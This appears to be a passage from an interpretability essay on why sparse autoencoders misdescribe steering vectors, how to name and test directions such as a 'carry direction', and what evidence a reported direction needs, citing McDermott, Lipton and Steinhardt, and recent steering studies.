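The output-score filter's benefit may not extend to other models. Liu and colleagues compared it with a filter based on their agent's descriptions at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, averaging the steering score over different shares of retained concepts. Their filter did 23.2 per cent better than no filter and 30.5 per cent better than the output-score filter, which implies that the output-score filter did about 6 per cent worse than no filter. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that a different score,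 based on changes in the model's confidence, selected better features than the output score in three models. So the original steering results understate what well-chosen SAE features can do, but researchers don't yet agree on how to choose them.

### Why an SAE can't simply list a steering vector's ingredients

If a mixed direction is fed into an SAE, the resulting list of active features is an unreliable description of the direction, even if every feature's label is correct. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* demonstrates this with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

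One problem is that a steering vector is not the kind of input the SAE learned to reconstruct. It is a difference between activations and is much shorter than a normal activation, so the encoder's constant term, b_enc, dominates the result. The researchers showed this by also feeding in a vector of zeros, which has no ingredients at all. Four of the five most active features were the same for both vectors:

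| Feature | Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| 15603 | 36.3 | 35.9 |
| 7589 | 18.9 | 19.8 |
| 2350 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve this. Normal activations contain components that are present whatever the text is about, and the encoder's constant term compensates for them. Subtracting one activation from another to get the steering vector removes these components, and lengthening the vector can't bring them back.

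The other problem, noted earlier, is that an ordinary SAE can't represent a decrease. Of the features active on the examples used to build the corrigibility vector, 51.2 per cent were more active on the examples without corrigibility. The vector should therefore contain negative amounts of these features, but the SAE can only assign them zero.

A negative amount of one feature can also appear as a positive amount of another. Feature 14004 was active on the examples without corrigibility, and its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517. Moving one unit in the direction opposite to feature 14004 therefore raises the projection on feature 3517 by 0.82. The SAE's output included feature 3517 as an ingredient, although that feature was rarely active on either set of examples.

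Hiramatsu and colleagues dealt with both problems by training an SAE on differences between activations. The corrigibility paper instead proposes passing the two activations separately through an ordinary SAE, then subtracting one list of feature activations from the other. Each input is then a normal activation, and the result can contain negative values.

Absorption could still make the list wrong. Suppose one text contains "short" where the other contains "small", and the SAE's "starts with S" feature activates on "small" but not on "short". The subtraction would show a change in "starts with S", although both words start with S.

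## How should a direction be named?

A direction's name should describe the strongest result that experiments have established about it. Many names describe the researcher's hypothesis instead, so someone who reads "carry direction" in a title can't tell whether the name describes a result or a hypothesis. This problem is much older than research on directions.

### Programs named after abilities

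In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised his colleagues for using "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine, in a later summary with the same title, explains that these are names for what a programmer would like a piece of code to do. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". By choosing that name, the researcher assumes what they have yet to show. McDermott advises calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

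The essay *Truly Part of You* describes the same test on a program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second label G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073. The program still runs as before, so any knowledge that seems lost came from the reader.

The test works on directions too. "Adding the carry direction turned 4s into 5s" suggests that the network stores a carry and that the researcher changed it. "Adding direction 17 turned 4s into 5s" describes the same experiment, but makes it obvious that the researcher still has to show how direction 17 relates to carrying.

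Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call such names suggestive definitions. An author gives a technical meaning to a word that already has an everyday one, and the word keeps its everyday connotations without any argument that they apply. Their examples include "thought vectors" and techniques called "curiosity" and "fear". They add that the damage is hard to undo, because once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later authors will confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it.

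Steering itself nearly got a name of this kind. In 2023, a group of researchers steered GPT-2 XL by taking the activations for one prompt, such as "Love", subtracting those for another, such as "Hate", and adding a multiple of the difference during other runs. They first called this "algebraic value editing". A reader objected that the name was pretentious, since nobody knows what a model's values are. One of the developers agreed and had already begun to replace it with "activation additions" for that reason. The developer thought the method might do anything from superficially changing a model's style to switching its priorities on and off. "Activation additions" is accurate across that range because it describes the operation, whereas "value editing" would have been accurate only if the method changed priorities. The old name remained for a while on the code repository and in some prediction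 markets.

### Five names for one direction

A researcher who has found a direction in a network that adds could give it any of these names, depending on the evidence:

| Name | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "Difference between sets A and B at layer L" | A record of the two sets, the layer and the token position | What the difference represents |
| "Direction from which the carry can be read" | Accuracy on new sums, compared with guessing and with predictions from the neighbouring digits | Whether the network uses it |
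| "Direction that raises the next digit" | A larger rise in the digit about to be written than random pushes of the same length produce | Whether the carry, the column sum or the digit itself is responsible |
| "Direction that changes the carry with column sum and result digit controlled" | Tests in which a changed carry leads to a different answer from a changed column sum or a changed digit | Whether other directions do the same |
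| "The carry direction" | All of the above, plus evidence that no other direction does the job and that this one does all of it | How far the result extends to other models and kinds of sum |

The first name is always safe, because it describes only how the researcher computed the direction. A direction can qualify for the second name without qualifying for the third, or the reverse. At most, Dalton's probe direction in Olmo qualifies for the second, and Wen and colleagues' direction in Qwen qualifies for a narrow version of the third, limited to 4s and 5s. No direction in a large language model has yet qualified for the fourth.

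The word "controlled" in the fourth name can't mean that the column sum and the result digit both stay constant, since changing the carry must change at least one of them. If the intervention comes before the network computes the result digit, the column sum should stay the same and the result digit should change later because of the new carry. A researcher can check the column sum by reading it after the intervention.

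### What "the" adds

Calling a direction "the carry direction" instead of "a direction that changes the carry" adds two claims. The first is uniqueness, that no other direction at that place would pass the same tests. The second is completeness, that the direction contains everything the network uses to represent the carry there.

A complete direction may not be unique, because adding an inert vector to it gives another direction that works equally well. Even a unique direction can be incomplete if, for example, the network stores part of the carry in a curved arrangement that no direction captures.

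An experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows how to test for completeness. The researchers computed vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread and justice. For each concept, they took the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for unrelated words. They then added one vector at a time at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B's 62 layers and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported detecting some concepts in nearly every trial and others in none. The researchers split the concepts into 242 that it detected in at least 32 per cent of trials and 258 that it detected less often. They then took the difference between the two groups' average vectors.

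One might call this the detection direction. If it were complete, giving an often-detected concept the projection of a rarely detected one should make the model miss it as often as the rarely detected ones. Exchanging the rest of the vector should change nothing. These are the average detection rates:

| Change to the concept vector | Often-detected concepts | Rarely detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
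| None | 66.1% | 8.8% |
| Projection on the direction comes from the other group | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Everything except that projection comes from the other group | 44.4% | 32.8% |

The direction and the rest of the vector matter about equally, so the researchers conclude that several directions carry the signal. They repeated the test with a direction from a regression that predicts each concept's detection rate. For often-detected concepts, swapping the projection on this direction lowered detection from 65.3 to 49.6 per cent, while swapping the rest lowered it to 31.6 per cent. Two reasonable ways of computing the direction thus gave different estimates of how much of the effect it accounts for.

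We could run the same test on a carry direction. The tens digits add to 7 in both 48 + 35 = 83 and 42 + 35 = 77, but only the first sum has a carry. At a layer where the network has not yet computed the result digit, we keep the first sum's projection on the carry direction and replace the rest of its activation with the second sum's. If the direction is complete, the tens digit of the answer should still be 8. If it becomes 7, the network also gets the carry from somewhere else in the activation.

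The name "the carry direction" also leaves out the layer, column and token position, so readers may assume that the same direction works at all of them.

### Labels from three sources

The same paper has a more systematic way of choosing labels than most. The researchers removed the mean-difference direction from the often-detected concept vectors and computed the three perpendicular directions along which the remainder varied most. They called these δPC1, δPC2 and δPC3, and based a label for each on three sources:

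1. The tokens whose logits the direction raises or lowers most when multiplied by the model's output weights.
2. The concepts with the largest positive and negative projections on it.
3. The text that the model writes when someone steers with it.

The paper labels one end of δPC2 "concrete" and the other "abstract". The abstract end promotes tokens such as "Theory" and "Definitions", and its concepts include Probability and Causality. Concepts at the concrete end include Eagles, Falcons and Beetles. Steering towards the abstract end made replies more philosophical, while steering the other way produced phrases like "adorable creatures". The paper labels the ends of δPC3 "emotions" and "careers". The entry for δPC3 lists tokens such as "torment" and "vocational" and concepts such as Guilt and Surgeons, but no steered text, although the paper describes all its labels as summaries of the three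 sources.

Many labels for sparse autoencoder features fit only what activates the feature or only what the feature does. A direction's label is less likely to have this problem when these sources agree.

The sources aren't independent, though. A principal component p is a weighted sum of the vectors it comes from:

p = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the vector for concept i, here with the mean-difference part removed, and wᵢ is proportional to that concept's position along p. Multiplying by the output weights U gives

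Up = w₁(Uv₁) + w₂(Uv₂) + … + wₙ(Uvₙ)

Apart from the normalisation before the output, the token scores of p are therefore a weighted sum of the concepts' token scores. If the vectors for Surgeons and Journalists both promote the word "profession", and both lie far towards one end of p, that end will tend to promote "profession" too. The first two sources would then agree because of how the researchers computed the direction. Steered text is more independent evidence, because the later layers also process the push. But part of the push reaches the output directly through the residual stream, so some words from the token list are likely to appear anyway.

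Several labels can also fit all three sources. The concrete concepts listed for δPC2 are all animals, and "adorable creatures" fits "animals" better than "concrete". The 500 concepts include Pillows, Silk and Mirrors, so one could check where these lie. If they are close to Eagles and Beetles, "concrete" is the better label, and if they are near the middle, "animals" is.

The mean-difference direction has the same problem. It promotes "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous", and steering along it made the model's replies more assertive and less cautious. The paper variously describes it as something like confidence, factual content and factual assertiveness. Confident falsehoods are assertive but not factual, so they could help to choose between these descriptions. "Concreteness" is another candidate, because prompts about concrete objects had large positive projections on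 this direction and prompts about abstract concepts had large negative ones. But δPC2, which is perpendicular to this direction, also has a label about concreteness. Either at least one of the two descriptions is incomplete, or the model represents concreteness along more than one direction.

Even a correct label may not explain the behaviour that led researchers to the direction. Steering either way along each of the three components made the model report an injected thought. Steering towards emotions and steering towards careers both had this effect, so neither end of the label explains the report.

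### Short names and long ones

Cautious names are easy to forget. McDermott wrote that the name of the General Problem Solver, an early program, had caused "needless excitement and distraction". The wiki page *General Problem Solver* quotes his alternative, "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". It is more accurate, but few people would use it in conversation, and even fewer would use "direction that changes the carry with column sum and result digit controlled".

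A bold name can also lead to better experiments, because it implies predictions that could turn out to be false. The name "truth direction", for example, implies that the direction should also work on negated statements, so when early probes failed on them, researchers had a failure to explain. The name "difference between sets A and B" would have given them no reason to expect success on negated statements. Lipton and Steinhardt likewise accept that suggestive language can be a source of inspiration if authors qualify it properly.

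"Introspective awareness" is a good example of both sides. The paper uses the phrase when a model reports an injected thought more often after an injection than without one, but most readers will take it to mean much more. The name also invites the objection that some vectors simply make the model more likely to answer "yes", and a more neutral name might not have prompted the researchers to test this. They steered with the difference between two concepts, first A minus B and then B minus A. If a single "yes" direction were responsible, at most one of these opposite pushes should work. Both worked for 23.3 per cent of 1,000 pairs of often-detected concepts.

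A short name causes the most trouble when other people repeat it. An author may define "carry direction" carefully in the methods section, but people who read only the abstract, or a citation in a later paper, don't see the definition. Lipton and Steinhardt describe how this happened with "internal covariate shift", a proposed explanation for why batch normalisation, a training technique, works. The original paper never specified how to measure the shift, and later research cast doubt on the explanation. Another paper nevertheless called it "well-known" that this shift makes deep networks hard to train.

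Such names can mislead even when they are meant as shorthand and specialists know what they mean. Mitchell argues that shorthand such as saying IBM's Watson "reads" and "understands" misleads the public and can also influence how experts think about their own systems. The effect on experts is probably the greater danger for directions, since most people who read about them are researchers deciding what to test next.

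A reasonable compromise is to use neutral names throughout, such as δPC1 to δPC3, and give the proposed meaning next to the name where it matters. Authors who prefer a meaningful name can choose one that describes the effect they measured, such as "4-to-5 vector", which is as short as "carry vector". It also helps to state in advance which result would make them drop the name.

### A reporting template

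Whatever the name, readers need seven pieces of information to judge it. The entries in this example are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 5,000 sums with a carry into the tens minus 5,000 without, with all ten result digits equally common in both sets |
| Site | Layer 12 of 32, last token of the prompt |
| Strength | 4 units, or 10% of the typical length of an activation; similar results from 3 to 6 units |
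| Target effect | The complete answer changes as a changed carry predicts in 71% of 500 new sums, and in 64% of those whose tens digits add up to 9 |
| Rival effects | Average change of 0.1 in the column sum that a probe reads; wrong units digit in 3% of sums |
| Controls | Random pushes of the same length give the predicted answer in 1% of sums, and a column-sum direction in 6%; probes can't read the result digit at this site |
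| Untested rivals | The sum of the units digits; the model's confidence in its answer |

This evidence would support the name "a layer-12 direction that changes the carry into the tens". The abstract could say that, in 71 per cent of new sums, a push along one direction at layer 12 changes the answer as a different carry would, and that the experiments did not separate the carry from the sum of the units digits. With both points in one sentence, anyone who copies it into another paper will copy the main condition too.

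Listing the untested rivals also helps other researchers decide what to test first. In 48 + 35 and 47 + 35, the units digits add up to 13 and 12, so the carry stays the same. In 45 + 35 and 44 + 35, they add up to 10 and 9, so the carry changes. A direction for the carry should give nearly the same projection for the first two problems and clearly different ones for the last two. A direction for the sum of the units digits should show a similar difference in both pairs.
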